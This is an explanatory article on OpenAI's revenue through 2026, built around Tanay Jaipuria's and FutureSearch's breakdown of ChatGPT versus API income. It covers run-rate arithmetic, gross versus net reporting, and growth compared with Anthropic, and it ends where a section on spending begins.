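# Tanay Jaipuria's analysis of OpenAI's revenue, growth and monetization

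## Who Tanay Jaipuria is and how annualized revenue is calculated

Tanay Jaipuria is a partner at the venture capital firm Wing and the author of *Tanay's Newsletter*, a free weekly about the business of technology. He has written about companies including OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. An October 2024 breakdown of OpenAI's revenue, credited to him and the forecasting firm FutureSearch, separated income from ChatGPT subscriptions and income from selling developers access to its models.

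OpenAI is a private company and does not publish regular accounts, so anyone writing about its revenue has to rely on official statements, leaks and estimates. Most of these give "annualized" revenue, which is one month's sales multiplied by 12. That figure can differ greatly from the company's actual revenue for a year, and for 2024 the gap was more than $2 billion.

### The investor and his newsletter

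According to his Wing biography, Jaipuria focuses on AI-powered applications and the data and AI infrastructure beneath them. He was previously a product manager at Meta, where he worked on news feed ranking and advertising on Facebook and on ways for creators to earn a living on Instagram. Before that he was a consultant at McKinsey. He has a computer science degree from Columbia and an MBA from Harvard. Garg announced in *Wing welcomes Tanay Jaipuria as partner* that Jaipuria would initially invest not in AI but in software for single industries, apps that spread through their own users, and web3 (blockchain-based services).

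Jaipuria started the newsletter before he took the job in AI. By June 2026 it had run for seven years and 179 issues, all free, according to Reletter's directory entry *Tanay's Newsletter*. In many issues, he uses a company's stock-market filing to work out how the company makes money. In May 2026 he did this for the Chinese robot maker Unitree and then for SpaceX, which had filed its prospectus on May 20, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026).

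*ServiceTitan's IPO*, an earlier piece that illustrates Jaipuria's method, analyzes the 2024 filing of a company that sells software to plumbers, electricians and heating engineers. He first split the company's revenue by type: about 70% came from subscriptions, about 25% from fees on payments made through the software, and the rest from professional services. He then compared total revenue with the $62 billion that ServiceTitan's customers had invoiced through the platform, and found that the company keeps roughly 1% of that amount. He also noted a clause that gave one group of late investors more shares the longer the company waited to list, and suggested that this may explain why it listed when it did. He gave both the company's revenue for the twelve months to July 2024, $685 million, and an "implied ARR" of $772 million. ARR, or annual recurring revenue, is a common name for annualized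 revenue.

Jaipuria also has a financial interest in the AI industry, though that doesn't make his arithmetic wrong. NFX's *Your Intro Paths to Tanay Jaipuria* lists his investments in Kay.ai, Billables AI and MadMen AI, all in seed rounds of $3 million to $5 million. Young companies that build AI applications commonly rent their models from OpenAI or a competitor, so part of OpenAI's revenue is a cost to the kind of company he backs. In *The plummeting cost of intelligence*, he told founders not to focus too much on the cost of running models because it was falling so fast. That is useful advice, but the post also helps him find deals, since it ends by inviting founders who are building on cheap AI to get in touch.

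### What OpenAI sells

Individuals pay OpenAI a monthly subscription for the better versions of ChatGPT. Organizations buy enterprise plans, which are versions of ChatGPT priced per seat (one per employee). Developers pay to use the models in their software through an API (application programming interface) and are charged by the token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Jaipuria's essay on falling costs reproduced a chart by the angel investor Elad Gil in which the price of a million tokens from a model of GPT-4's quality fell from $180 to less than $1 in 18 months.

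All of these products depend on two kinds of computing. Training builds a model, and OpenAI pays for it before the model earns anything. Inference is running the finished model, which OpenAI pays for with every answer. A subscriber who asks ten times as many questions costs more to serve but pays the same fee, while an API customer who sends ten times as many tokens pays ten times as much.

Recognized revenue is the amount a company books for a period that has ended, such as a calendar year. Annualized revenue, or run rate, is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. A company with $500 million of sales in December has a run rate of $6 billion, regardless of how much it sold from January to November.

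The word "recurring" in ARR suggests a base of contracts that renew, which would be firmer than annualized revenue. Only some of OpenAI's revenue fits that description, since API customers can use less next month. When OpenAI announced $10 billion of ARR in June 2025, the total included consumer products, business versions of ChatGPT and the API, according to a news report quoted in Willison's *OpenAI hits $10 billion in annual recurring revenue fueled by ChatGPT growth*. The total excluded licensing revenue from Microsoft and large one-time deals.

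### Where the figures come from

Short of audited accounts, the best evidence of a company's revenue is an on-the-record statement by a named executive. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025) bases its account of 2024 on two such statements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put ARR at $3.4 billion in June 2024, and the chief financial officer put full-year revenue at $3.7 billion. FutureSearch has since replaced the forecasts on that page, but the 2024 figures are still usable.

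Leaks are the next source, and they vary a lot in quality. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on September 29, 2026 that OpenAI's ARR was nearing $70 billion, citing unnamed people familiar with the company's finances. Ten days later, The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) put the September figure at about $50 billion.

Outside estimates fill the gaps between company statements and leaks. The research group Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's revenue for 2023 and 2024 by collecting figures from press reports and fitting a curve of constant percentage growth to them. Many of those figures trace back to investor materials or company statements, so any errors in those sources also affect the estimate.

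A public filing removes much of this guesswork. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models and OpenAI's closest rival, has filed one. Tunguz used it in *The 10x Wall* to report that Anthropic's revenue grew 11.9-fold to $4.6 billion. OpenAI confidentially filed its own draft on June 8, 2026, according to FutureSearch.

### From run rate to a year's revenue

Anyone can estimate a company's revenue over a period from its run rates at the start and end and an assumption about the path between them. FutureSearch estimated that OpenAI's run rate was $6 billion at the end of 2024. A reasonable starting point for the end of 2023 is $2 billion, the figure What Did OpenAI Do This Week's *Revenue Dreams, API Schemes, and a $20 Billion Question* used as the start of the company's reported climb to $20 billion.

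Suppose the run rate grew by the same percentage every month. To triple in a year it has to grow about 9.6% a month. If t is the fraction of the year that has passed, the run rate at that moment is 2 × 3^t, in billions of dollars a year. Revenue for the year is the area under this curve from t = 0 to t = 1, which works out as the rise in the run rate divided by the natural logarithm of its growth multiple:

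(6 − 2) / ln 3 = 4 / 1.0986 ≈ 3.64

That is about $3.6 billion, close to the $3.7 billion the chief financial officer gave. Steady growth would put annualized revenue at $2 billion × √3, or about $3.46 billion, halfway through the year, which is also close to Altman's June figure of $3.4 billion.

The result changes a little with the inputs, but no reasonable choice brings it close to $6 billion. If the $2 billion is December 2023's sales times 12, and one adds up the twelve months of 2024 instead of using a smooth curve, the total is $3.8 billion. If the formula starts from the same $2 billion but ends at $5.5 billion, the year-end figure in the report that Willison quoted, it gives $3.5 billion.

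This is because a growing company earns less in most months than it does in December. On this curve, OpenAI's run rate did not pass $4 billion until mid-August. The $6 billion figure therefore overstates 2024 revenue by more than 60%.

The size of the overstatement depends only on growth. A company whose run rate doubles over a year books about 72% of its year-end run rate as revenue for that year, and one whose run rate grows tenfold books 39%. ServiceTitan's figures are a good check on the formula because both come from a filing. Its revenue was growing 24% a year, for which the formula predicts 90%, and its $685 million in revenue was 89% of its $772 million run rate. Confusing the two measures is therefore a small error for an ordinary software company but a large one for a company growing as fast as OpenAI.

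People do confuse annualized revenue with revenue for the year. The report that Willison quoted said that OpenAI "was around $5.5 billion in ARR" for all of the previous year, which cannot be right as written because a run rate is measured at a particular time. A reader would naturally take the figure for OpenAI's 2024 revenue and overestimate that revenue by almost half.

### Zitron's objection

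The writer Ed Zitron criticized the public use of annualized revenue figures in his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, in August 2025. He concedes that the measure is standard among private software companies and not inherently wrong. But he argues that when OpenAI and Anthropic announce or leak a number with "annual" in its name and the press repeats it, readers believe the companies have earned, or are sure to earn, money they have yet to book.

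Multiplying a month's revenue by 12 also doesn't account for customers who will cancel or for seasonal changes. Zitron suspects that students drop ChatGPT over the summer, though he admits he has no data on this. The "month" may not be a calendar month either. In the summer of 2025, one outlet put OpenAI's run rate at $12 billion, and within days another put it at $13 billion. Zitron suspected that the company was shifting the 30-day window. *How VCs and founders use inflated ARR to crown AI startups*, a TechCrunch article reposted by PoweredByAI, describes similarly loose calculations among startups, which may extrapolate a run rate from a quarter, a month, a week or even a single day.

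These errors don't average out, because a company that chooses when to disclose, and over which window, will tend to choose a good month. It has most reason to do so while it is raising money, and no auditor signs the result. The September 2026 episode goes further than Zitron's objection in 2025, which was mainly that people misread the figure. The figure itself was wrong in 2026 ($70 billion is 40% more than $50 billion), and only people inside the company could correct it.

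Jaipuria overreaches in places, such as when he writes that public companies generally don't use ARR because they have to report actual figures. Tunguz found $784 million of ARR in the filing of Rubrik, a data-security company. But a filing also has to give audited revenue, so readers can compare the two, as Jaipuria did with ServiceTitan.

The more interesting evidence against him is his own. Zitron gathered every run rate he could find for OpenAI, assumed compound growth between them, and added up the months, which is the calculation above with more data points. He got $3.616 billion for 2024, about 2% below the company's figure. The leaked and announced numbers he distrusts were good enough, read correctly, to recover the year's revenue. (Both sides of that comparison do come from OpenAI in the end, so it is a test of consistency more than of truth.)

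Investors also want the run rate because when a company triples in size in a year, its last full-year revenue describes a much smaller business than the current one. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's run rate at $13 billion in August 2025 and over $40 billion a year later. OpenAI recognized $3.7 billion in revenue for 2024, but if it had stopped growing that December and kept its customers, it would have booked $6 billion in 2025. A year-end run rate is higher than revenue for the year just finished, but still lower than the next year's revenue if growth continues.

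For the same reason, the run rate can show a slowdown early. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, no higher than two months before, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Recognized revenue for 2026 will be far above that for 2025, so the two annual totals alone will not show that the run rate was flat in the autumn.

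## How OpenAI's revenue divides between ChatGPT and the API

In early October 2024, Jaipuria and FutureSearch estimated that ChatGPT subscriptions made up about 73% of OpenAI's revenue and that API sales made up more than 85% of Anthropic's. This account of their analysis comes second-hand from a short note published online on October 3. The note credits them jointly, gives only the conclusion that OpenAI depends far less on its API than Anthropic does, and attributes nothing else to Jaipuria.

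In an estimate published that July, FutureSearch put ChatGPT's share at about 85%. The 73% figure therefore came from another source, most likely OpenAI's own financial documents.

### FutureSearch's estimate for June 2024

FutureSearch started from Altman's total of $3.4 billion, which Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023*. It estimated how many people paid for each version of ChatGPT, multiplied each number by that version's price, and treated the rest of the total as API revenue. The shares below are based on the results for June 12, which dschwarz, Phillips and colleagues (2024) gave in *A breakdown of OpenAI's revenue*.

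| Product | Paying users | Price per month | Annualized revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus (individuals) | 7.7 million | $20 | $1.9 billion | 56% |
| ChatGPT Enterprise (large organizations) | 1.2 million | $50 | $714 million | 21% |
| ChatGPT Team (small groups) | 980,000 | $25 | $290 million | 8% |
| API | n/a | by the token | $510 million | 15% |

The three versions of ChatGPT account for 85% of OpenAI's $3.4 billion in revenue. The API figure of $510 million is exactly 15% of the total, so FutureSearch probably rounded the API's share first and then calculated the dollar amount from it. Calculating ChatGPT revenue from the unrounded user counts leaves about $540 million for the API.

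Some of these counts are much better supported than others. For Plus, FutureSearch had data from emailed receipts, and it used mobile subscriber figures to infer how many people paid outside the United States. For Enterprise, it had a seat count OpenAI had announced (600,000 in April) and a price OpenAI had quoted to someone who inquired, and it projected two months of growth from a few data points. It had no count for Team, so it used the ratio of team to enterprise seats from comparable apps. AI tools did most of FutureSearch's research, but they could not find a good ratio, so people had to step in.

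The API figure is what remains after subtracting the first three rows, so any error in those rows also changes it. FutureSearch said it had made conservative choices, so ChatGPT's true revenue might be substantially higher than its estimate but was unlikely to be much lower. That would make 15% a ceiling for the API's share, which is how FutureSearch described it in Gradient Flow's interview *OpenAI’s $125B Claim*.

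### Why 85% became 73%

On September 27, 2024, the New York Times reported on OpenAI financial documents it had reviewed. The company expected about $3.7 billion in sales that year, with $2.7 billion, or about 73%, from ChatGPT and $1 billion from "other businesses using its technology" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

The Anthropic figure probably has a similar source. Three days before the Times report, CNBC described a document in which Anthropic told investors what it expected to earn in 2024. Willison (2024) also transcribed that broadcast, which said chatbot subscriptions would make up 15% of sales, professional services 2%, and the API nearly all the rest. That puts the API's share slightly under 85%, so "more than 85%" is a little too high.

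Jaipuria's figures may also have come from the research firm Sacra. In *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, Asplund estimated annualized revenue of $2.9 billion for ChatGPT and $1.08 billion for OpenAI's API, against $120 million for Claude subscriptions and $664 million for Anthropic's API. Those estimates also put ChatGPT at 73% of OpenAI's revenue and the API at 85% of Anthropic's, so we can't tell from the percentages alone which set Jaipuria used. Sacra describes the figures as its own estimates, but it may not have produced them independently of OpenAI's documents, which show a very similar split.

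Changes in OpenAI's business between June and September probably don't explain the drop in ChatGPT's share of revenue. FutureSearch put the number of Plus subscribers at 7.7 million in June, and by September OpenAI had more than 10 million. Total revenue grew much more slowly over the summer, to $300 million in August, or $3.6 billion annualized, so ChatGPT's share should, if anything, have risen.

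The better explanation is that FutureSearch counted too many business seats. *OpenAI's Financials*, FutureSearch's review of its own work, compares its June estimates with an email from OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, that leaked in September. FutureSearch had estimated 2.2 million users on Enterprise and Team, but according to the email, only 1 million users were on plans that cost more than Plus. Even in February 2025, OpenAI had only about 2 million paying business users, including those on its plan for universities, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI hits 3 million business subscribers*.

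Correcting the seat counts alone brings ChatGPT's share of revenue within two percentage points of the October figure. FutureSearch now thinks Team had about 100,000 users. If the other 900,000 were on Enterprise, the two plans brought in about $570 million a year instead of $1 billion. ChatGPT Plus brought in about $1.85 billion from 7.7 million subscribers, so ChatGPT earned about $2.4 billion of the $3.4 billion, or 71%.

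### How large was the API?

The same correction leaves about $980 million in revenue from outside ChatGPT, nearly twice FutureSearch's figure for the API. This difference is relevant to a dispute that FutureSearch believes it won.

The Information had reported that OpenAI's API was already at $1 billion of annualized revenue in March 2024, triple its level in mid-2023. When a reader raised this under the post by dschwarz and colleagues, Phillips replied that this figure would make OpenAI's growth look strange. Phillips put Plus and Enterprise together at about $1.9 billion at the start of April and allowed $300 million for smaller sources. Adding $1 billion for the API would bring the total to $3.2 billion. OpenAI would then have added $1.2 billion in the first three months of the year but only $200 million between the start of April and mid-June, when Altman's figure was $3.4 billion.

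This is a sensible way to test a leak, but the result depends on the $1.9 billion figure. In its 2025 forecast, FutureSearch gave 3.9 million Plus subscribers for March 2024 and 600,000 Enterprise seats for April. At $20 and $50 a month, those come to about $1.3 billion a year. The total at the start of April is then $2.6 billion, even with $1 billion of API revenue, which leaves an unsurprising $800 million of growth by mid-June.

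FutureSearch nevertheless concludes in its review that its API estimate of about $500 million was "on target" and that The Information had badly overestimated the API business. That conclusion seems hard to reconcile with the review's other findings. If FutureSearch overestimated Team by about 880,000 seats, another source must account for some $260 million a year, but FutureSearch says its Plus count was right and its Enterprise count was, if anything, too high.

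The Information's figure also fits poorly with OpenAI's documents. If the API business had tripled between mid-2023 and March 2024 to reach $1 billion a year, and had kept growing at that pace, it would have brought in about $1.7 billion over 2024. In the documents, OpenAI expected $1 billion from everything outside ChatGPT. That amount may also include Microsoft's payments for reselling OpenAI's models, which the reader who had questioned FutureSearch's estimate put at $200 million a year, again citing The Information. An API business of around $800 million a year in mid-2024 would fit the documents best, so FutureSearch's estimate was probably too low and The Information probably dated the $1 billion too early.

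In October 2024, however, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that consumer subscriptions made up 75% of revenue, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Subscriptions Account for 75% of OpenAI’s Revenue*. Taken literally, that leaves a quarter of revenue for business seats and the API together, which would put the API closer to FutureSearch's estimate. But the documents behind the Times reports, as quoted by Willison (2024), showed roughly 10 million people paying $20 a month, which would come to $2.4 billion a year, or two-thirds of August's annualized revenue. Friar may have been counting some business plans as well.

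### What the comparison with Anthropic leaves out

OpenAI and Anthropic also count sales through cloud providers differently, which exaggerates the contrast that Jaipuria drew. According to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, Anthropic can record the full $100 when a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider, while OpenAI records only its share of certain partner sales. OpenAI's reported API revenue therefore understates what customers spend on its API.

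The Information reported that Microsoft's resale of OpenAI's models had recently reached $1 billion in annualized revenue. OpenAI's cut was about $200 million. If that cut is included in the $1 billion that OpenAI expected from outside ChatGPT in 2024, counting Microsoft's sales in full would raise OpenAI's total for the year from $3.7 billion to roughly $4.5 billion and lower ChatGPT's share from 73% to roughly 60%. Anthropic's subscriptions were at 15% of revenue, so Jaipuria's conclusion still holds, but the gap is smaller.

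The Information noted that both companies' projections implied that their sources of growth would stay the same. In July 2024, dschwarz and colleagues judged that consumers mattered much more to OpenAI than enterprises did, but that "this may change abruptly" because enterprise sales were growing so fast.

### Business customers overtake consumers

At a Goldman Sachs conference in 2025, an OpenAI executive described the company as 70% consumer and 30% enterprise, with about 5 million paid business seats, according to Briefly's *Top OpenAI exec dishes at a Goldman Sachs conference*. Garfinkle (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business* that leaked accounts put revenue for that year at $13.07 billion. If the 70/30 split held all year, the business side would have brought in $3.9 billion, more than the whole company did in 2024.

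In August 2026, OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar told shareholders that the company had started the year with a "60-40" split between consumer and enterprise revenue, and that enterprise revenue had now passed consumer revenue. OpenAI had not expected the two to be level until the end of the year. TNW's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT* reports that total revenue rose 20% in July and revenue from business customers rose 32%. Since consumer and enterprise revenue were about equal at the end of July, consumer revenue must have grown by about 10% that month.

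The gap has probably widened since. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion and more than half came from business customers (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*). OpenAI also says its enterprise run rate doubled during the quarter (Neely, 2026, *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)*). Working back from July puts that run rate at about $15 billion at the end of June. Doubling it gives $30 billion, or 60% of September's total of about $50 billion.

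That 60% is more trustworthy than anything based on the first reports. Mills wrote in September that enterprise sales had more than doubled since July, but the $70 billion total in the same report counted partner sales in full, so some of that growth could have come from a change in accounting. However, OpenAI repeated the claim about doubling after the correction, which didn't affect Friar's August figures.

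Sacra's current profile, *OpenAI*, also puts enterprise above 50% of revenue, but this adds little independent support because that share and the profile's $40 billion run rate match what Friar told shareholders. Sacra also notes that annualized revenue excludes Microsoft licensing. This matches what OpenAI said in June 2025, in the report Willison quoted, but may not hold for the 2026 totals.

### "Enterprise" and "API" are different categories

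Jaipuria's 2024 figures split revenue by product, while the 2026 figures split it by customer, so the two can't be compared directly. They don't show that ChatGPT fell from 73% of revenue to less than half, although TNW's headline, in which enterprise revenue has "overtaken ChatGPT", could be read that way. A company that buys ChatGPT for its staff counts toward ChatGPT in the 2024 split and toward enterprise in the 2026 split. The API almost certainly counts as enterprise too, since the 2026 split has only two categories and they add up to 100%.

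By a rough estimate, ChatGPT brought in 71% to 74% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026. Sacra puts the run rate at $20 billion for 2025, so a 60-40 split means $12 billion from consumers and $8 billion from businesses. OpenAI had more than 9 million paying business users in February. At the $20 to $25 a month that Sacra lists for a standard business seat, they paid $2.2 billion to $2.7 billion a year, though Enterprise customers may have paid more per seat. The estimate adds this business revenue to the $12 billion from consumers.

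The revenue mix had hardly changed by the start of 2026 under Jaipuria's definition, although enterprise's share had grown from 30% to 40% under OpenAI's. The estimate's accuracy depends on customers paying list prices, and large buyers often get discounts. It also doesn't cover the autumn, when business revenue was several times larger.

In January 2026 Altman said that the API had added more than $1 billion of annualized revenue in a single month, according to Longterm Wiki, which cites Business Insider. That is about twice FutureSearch's June 2024 estimate for the entire API. In its 2025 forecast, FutureSearch expected falling prices and easy switching between suppliers to hold the API back. Its median scenario for mid-2027 had $5 billion from the API and $9 billion from ChatGPT's enterprise plans, but business revenue as a whole passed $20 billion a year before that date.

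FutureSearch was right about prices. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens at its launch in March 2023. By October 2026, the far more capable GPT-6.1 Sol cost $2 and $10, according to Sacra. Customers have more than made up for the lower prices by using more tokens, especially through software agents that work on a task for a long time.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is one of those products, and it fits neither of the 2024 categories well. ChatGPT subscriptions include some Codex use, but businesses that exceed their allowance buy extra credits, so they can be billed by usage much as API customers are. A precise split between subscription and API revenue would now depend on where OpenAI books those credits. Sacra reports 20 million weekly users for OpenAI's coding and work products together but no separate revenue for Codex.

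OpenAI had no advertising revenue when Jaipuria made his breakdown. It began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August they were bringing in close to $1 billion annualized, according to TNW, or about 2.5% of total revenue. OpenAI at first asked advertisers to commit at least $200,000 to a trial, but it has since dropped the minimum and opened a self-service system. The ad business has tens of thousands of advertisers and operates in more than 40 countries, according to Sacra.

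## How fast OpenAI has grown compared with software companies and Anthropic

OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $2 billion at the end of 2023 to about $50 billion in the autumn of 2026, roughly tripling every year. Technology companies that large almost never double in a year. Anthropic grew even faster and overtook OpenAI in 2026. Jaipuria has no known comparison of these growth rates, so the ones here come from other analysts.

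### OpenAI's revenue year by year

SaaStr, a trade blog for founders of software companies, puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024, $20 billion at the end of 2025 and $24 billion in April 2026. The blog describes this as tripling every year, but growing from $20 billion to $24 billion in about three months is a pace of only roughly 2.1 times a year.

The run rate passed $40 billion by August and reached about $50 billion in September. According to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, quarterly revenue rose nearly 50% after a period of slower growth.

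That $10 billion fits a September run rate of $50 billion better than the nearly $70 billion given in an earlier leak. Revenue grew 20% in July, so a run rate of $40 billion at the end of that month means about $33 billion at the end of June. Steady growth from there to $50 billion over three months would bring in a little over $10 billion, while growth to $70 billion would bring in more than $12 billion.

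OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November. In *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, Forlini (2026) linked the two-month stall to the company's newest models. OpenAI released those models only in November, so they can explain at most part of it.

Recognized revenue has grown at a similar pace. It was $3.7 billion in 2024 and, according to leaked accounts, $13.07 billion in 2025, about 3.5 times as much. It is expected to grow about 2.7-fold in 2026, to around $35 billion, according to Bloomberg's reporting as summarized by 董 in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*.

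OpenAI still looks likely to meet its 2026 forecast, even after the flat autumn. Based on the figures above, revenue for the four quarters is roughly $5.5 billion, $6.7 billion, $10 billion and $12.5 billion, for a total of just under $35 billion. But OpenAI also expected its run rate to be close to $70 billion by the end of the year, which would now require a 40% rise in December alone.

### How to compare growth rates

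A fair comparison uses the same measure for both companies, starts them at the same size and states growth per year. To get the annual growth multiple, divide the final revenue by the starting revenue and raise the result to the power of one over the number of years. Epoch AI tracked OpenAI's rise from $2 billion at the end of 2023 to $13 billion in August 2025, a period of about 1.6 years:

(13 / 2)^(1/1.6) ≈ 3.2

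At that rate, Epoch expected OpenAI to pass $20 billion by the end of 2025, which it did. Extending the calculation to $50 billion at the end of November 2026 gives an average of 3.0, only slightly lower than before despite the slower periods.

Starting size affects growth rates because a small company can multiply its revenue with one successful product. OpenAI reportedly had $28 million in revenue in 2022, and ChatGPT raised that to $1 billion annualized in 2023. A company that already earns billions is unlikely to grow by the same multiple. Epoch therefore compares OpenAI and Anthropic from the point when each reached $1 billion in annualized revenue.

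### Software companies

It is "extremely rare" for a technology company with over $1 billion in revenue to grow more than 100% a year, according to Epoch's August 2026 analysis by You and Bye. OpenAI's run rate has grown that fast in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Their support for the general claim is thin, consisting of a footnote that quotes another newsletter, Exponential View, as saying that people had thought such growth impossible at a multibillion-dollar scale.

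An earlier Epoch comparison is better evidence because it counts companies. The Decoder reports that Epoch found only seven US companies in fifty years that grew from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual sales within a decade. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years each, or average growth of about 39% a year. Google took ten years, or about 26% a year.

OpenAI has reportedly forecast $100 billion in revenue for 2028 or 2029. If it books $35 billion in 2026, it would have to grow about 70% a year to get there by 2028, or about 42% a year to get there by 2029. The slower rate is close to Meta's average over its seven years. Meeting the forecast would still set a record, mostly because of how much OpenAI has already grown.

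Some comparisons exaggerate how much faster OpenAI has grown than other companies. In a post about OpenAI reaching $12 billion of ARR, SaaStr notes that Netflix took about 21 years to reach $15.8 billion in revenue. SaaStr counts from Netflix's founding in 1997, a decade before its move to streaming, but its "three-year sprint" for OpenAI leaves out the years before ChatGPT. It also compares Netflix's revenue for a full year with OpenAI's run rate.

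Even a fair comparison of revenue leaves out a difference in costs. An ordinary software company such as ServiceTitan can add a subscriber at little extra cost, while OpenAI needs more chips and data centers before it can serve more customers. A shortage of computing can limit its sales even when demand is strong. But OpenAI's API revenue can jump without a new contract, whereas a company that charges by the seat usually has to sell more seats.

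### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI

| Date | OpenAI's annualized revenue | Anthropic's annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $6 billion | $1 billion |
| End of 2025 | $20 billion | $9 billion |
| Early April 2026 | $24 billion | $30 billion |
| End of July 2026 | over $40 billion | $65 billion |
| Autumn 2026 | $50 billion | $81 billion |

Anthropic's recognized revenue for 2025 was $4.6 billion, about a third of OpenAI's. But since reaching $1 billion, Anthropic had grown about tenfold a year and OpenAI 3.4-fold, and Epoch AI projected that Anthropic's revenue would catch up with OpenAI's in mid-2026.

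Epoch AI was cautious about this forecast, noting in its newsletter that growth this fast often slows and that Anthropic's had already dropped to sevenfold a year since July 2025. At that rate, starting from the year-end figures in the table, the crossing would have been delayed until early 2027.

Anthropic more than tripled its run rate in the first quarter of 2026. In April it announced a run rate of $30 billion, a week after OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month, according to Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI*. Coding agents may have become good enough to take off around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model in late 2025, according to You and Bye.

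Anthropic grew much faster than OpenAI from a similar level of revenue. OpenAI took about 15 months to go from $10 billion in June 2025 to $50 billion, while Anthropic went from $9 billion to $65 billion in seven months.

Anthropic's actual revenue passed OpenAI's soon after its run rate did. This first happened in the second quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026). Calculated from third-quarter growth rates, second-quarter revenue was about $11.6 billion for Anthropic and $6.7 billion for OpenAI.

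Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to an amended version of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026).

That was still a slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's revenue grew 45% over the previous quarter, slightly less than OpenAI's. It was also the first quarter in which Anthropic added fewer dollars of revenue than in the quarter before, according to *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). But its run rate then jumped to $81 billion within a month, according to a November filing in which the company also warned of slower growth ahead (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*).

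Some of Anthropic's growth may have come from customers switching from OpenAI, so You and Bye also add the two companies' revenue together, which removes the effect of switching between them. Combined annualized revenue grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026.

The autumn figures bring the total to about $131 billion, up 25% in roughly three months. At that rate, it would grow about 2.4-fold in a year. The two companies are still growing faster than almost any other company their size, but much more slowly than in the first half of the year.

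### Gross and net reporting

The two companies calculate the figures in the table differently. Anthropic reports sales through cloud partners gross, while OpenAI reports some of them net. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a partner that keeps $20, either company ends up with $80, but Anthropic books $100 of revenue and a $20 expense, while OpenAI books $80 of revenue when it reports the sale net.

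Both methods can comply with accounting rules. The choice depends on which company controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product, as accounting professor Francine McKenna explains in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*.

Net reporting would lower Anthropic's figure by only 6% to 10%, according to an Axios source who knows the company's finances. That would have cut its August lead over OpenAI from $25 billion to between $19 billion and $21 billion. The lead on the autumn figures would shrink from $31 billion to between $23 billion and $26 billion. Even if every Anthropic sale went through a partner that kept 20%, its net run rate would be about $65 billion, still above OpenAI's $50 billion.

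Converting OpenAI's figure to gross revenue narrows the gap much more. The $70 billion figure leaked in September was an attempt to make that conversion for investors, according to Mills, and it raised OpenAI's total by 40%. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue annualizes to $68 billion, so the two companies were about level by that measure at the end of September.

The size of the partner's cut probably explains why the two conversions differ so much. OpenAI's share of Microsoft's $1 billion in resales in 2024 was about $200 million. On those terms, a $100 sale adds $20 to OpenAI's reported revenue, and converting it to gross adds another $80. The terms may have changed since. According to 董, investors who tried to convert the 2026 figures concluded that they lacked the information to do so accurately.

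The gross figure also makes it uncertain when Anthropic overtook OpenAI. In April 2026, *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it* (Albergotti, 2026) disputed that Anthropic was ahead. If counting partner sales would have raised OpenAI's total by 40% then too, its run rate was about $34 billion against Anthropic's $30 billion, and Albergotti was right. The same adjustment to second-quarter revenue gives OpenAI about $9.4 billion, still less than Anthropic's $11.6 billion. Anthropic was therefore probably ahead by the summer on either measure.

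Net revenue better shows what a company has available to pay its own costs, while gross revenue better shows how much customers spend on its models. When calculating growth, using the same measure throughout matters more than which one is used. Comparing OpenAI's $40 billion for July with the $70 billion reported in September mixes the two measures and gives growth of 75% in two months, when the like-for-like figure was about 25%.

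### What this means for the 2024 contrast

OpenAI's subscription business was several times larger than Anthropic's API business when Jaipuria and FutureSearch compared them. Anthropic, which relied on its API, has since moved ahead of OpenAI with what SaaStr estimates is about 5% as many consumer users as ChatGPT. Neowin reported that more than 1,000 of Anthropic's business customers were each spending over $1 million a year in April 2026.

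The difference between flat fees and pricing by the token helps explain this. To earn more from subscriptions, OpenAI has to find more subscribers or persuade existing ones to buy a more expensive plan. Anthropic already sold mainly through its API when coding agents became popular, so its revenue rose with every extra token customers used.

OpenAI's consumer business also grew, reaching about $20 billion in annualized revenue in August 2026, more than three times the whole company's run rate at the end of 2024. Business revenue grew faster than consumer revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

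Revenue that depends on use is also easier to lose, because a developer who pays by the token can send the next job to whichever company has the better model that month. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's weaker third quarter partly to users' dislike of several Claude Opus models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra, though a seasonal dip may have contributed.

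## What OpenAI spends and whether revenue can cover it

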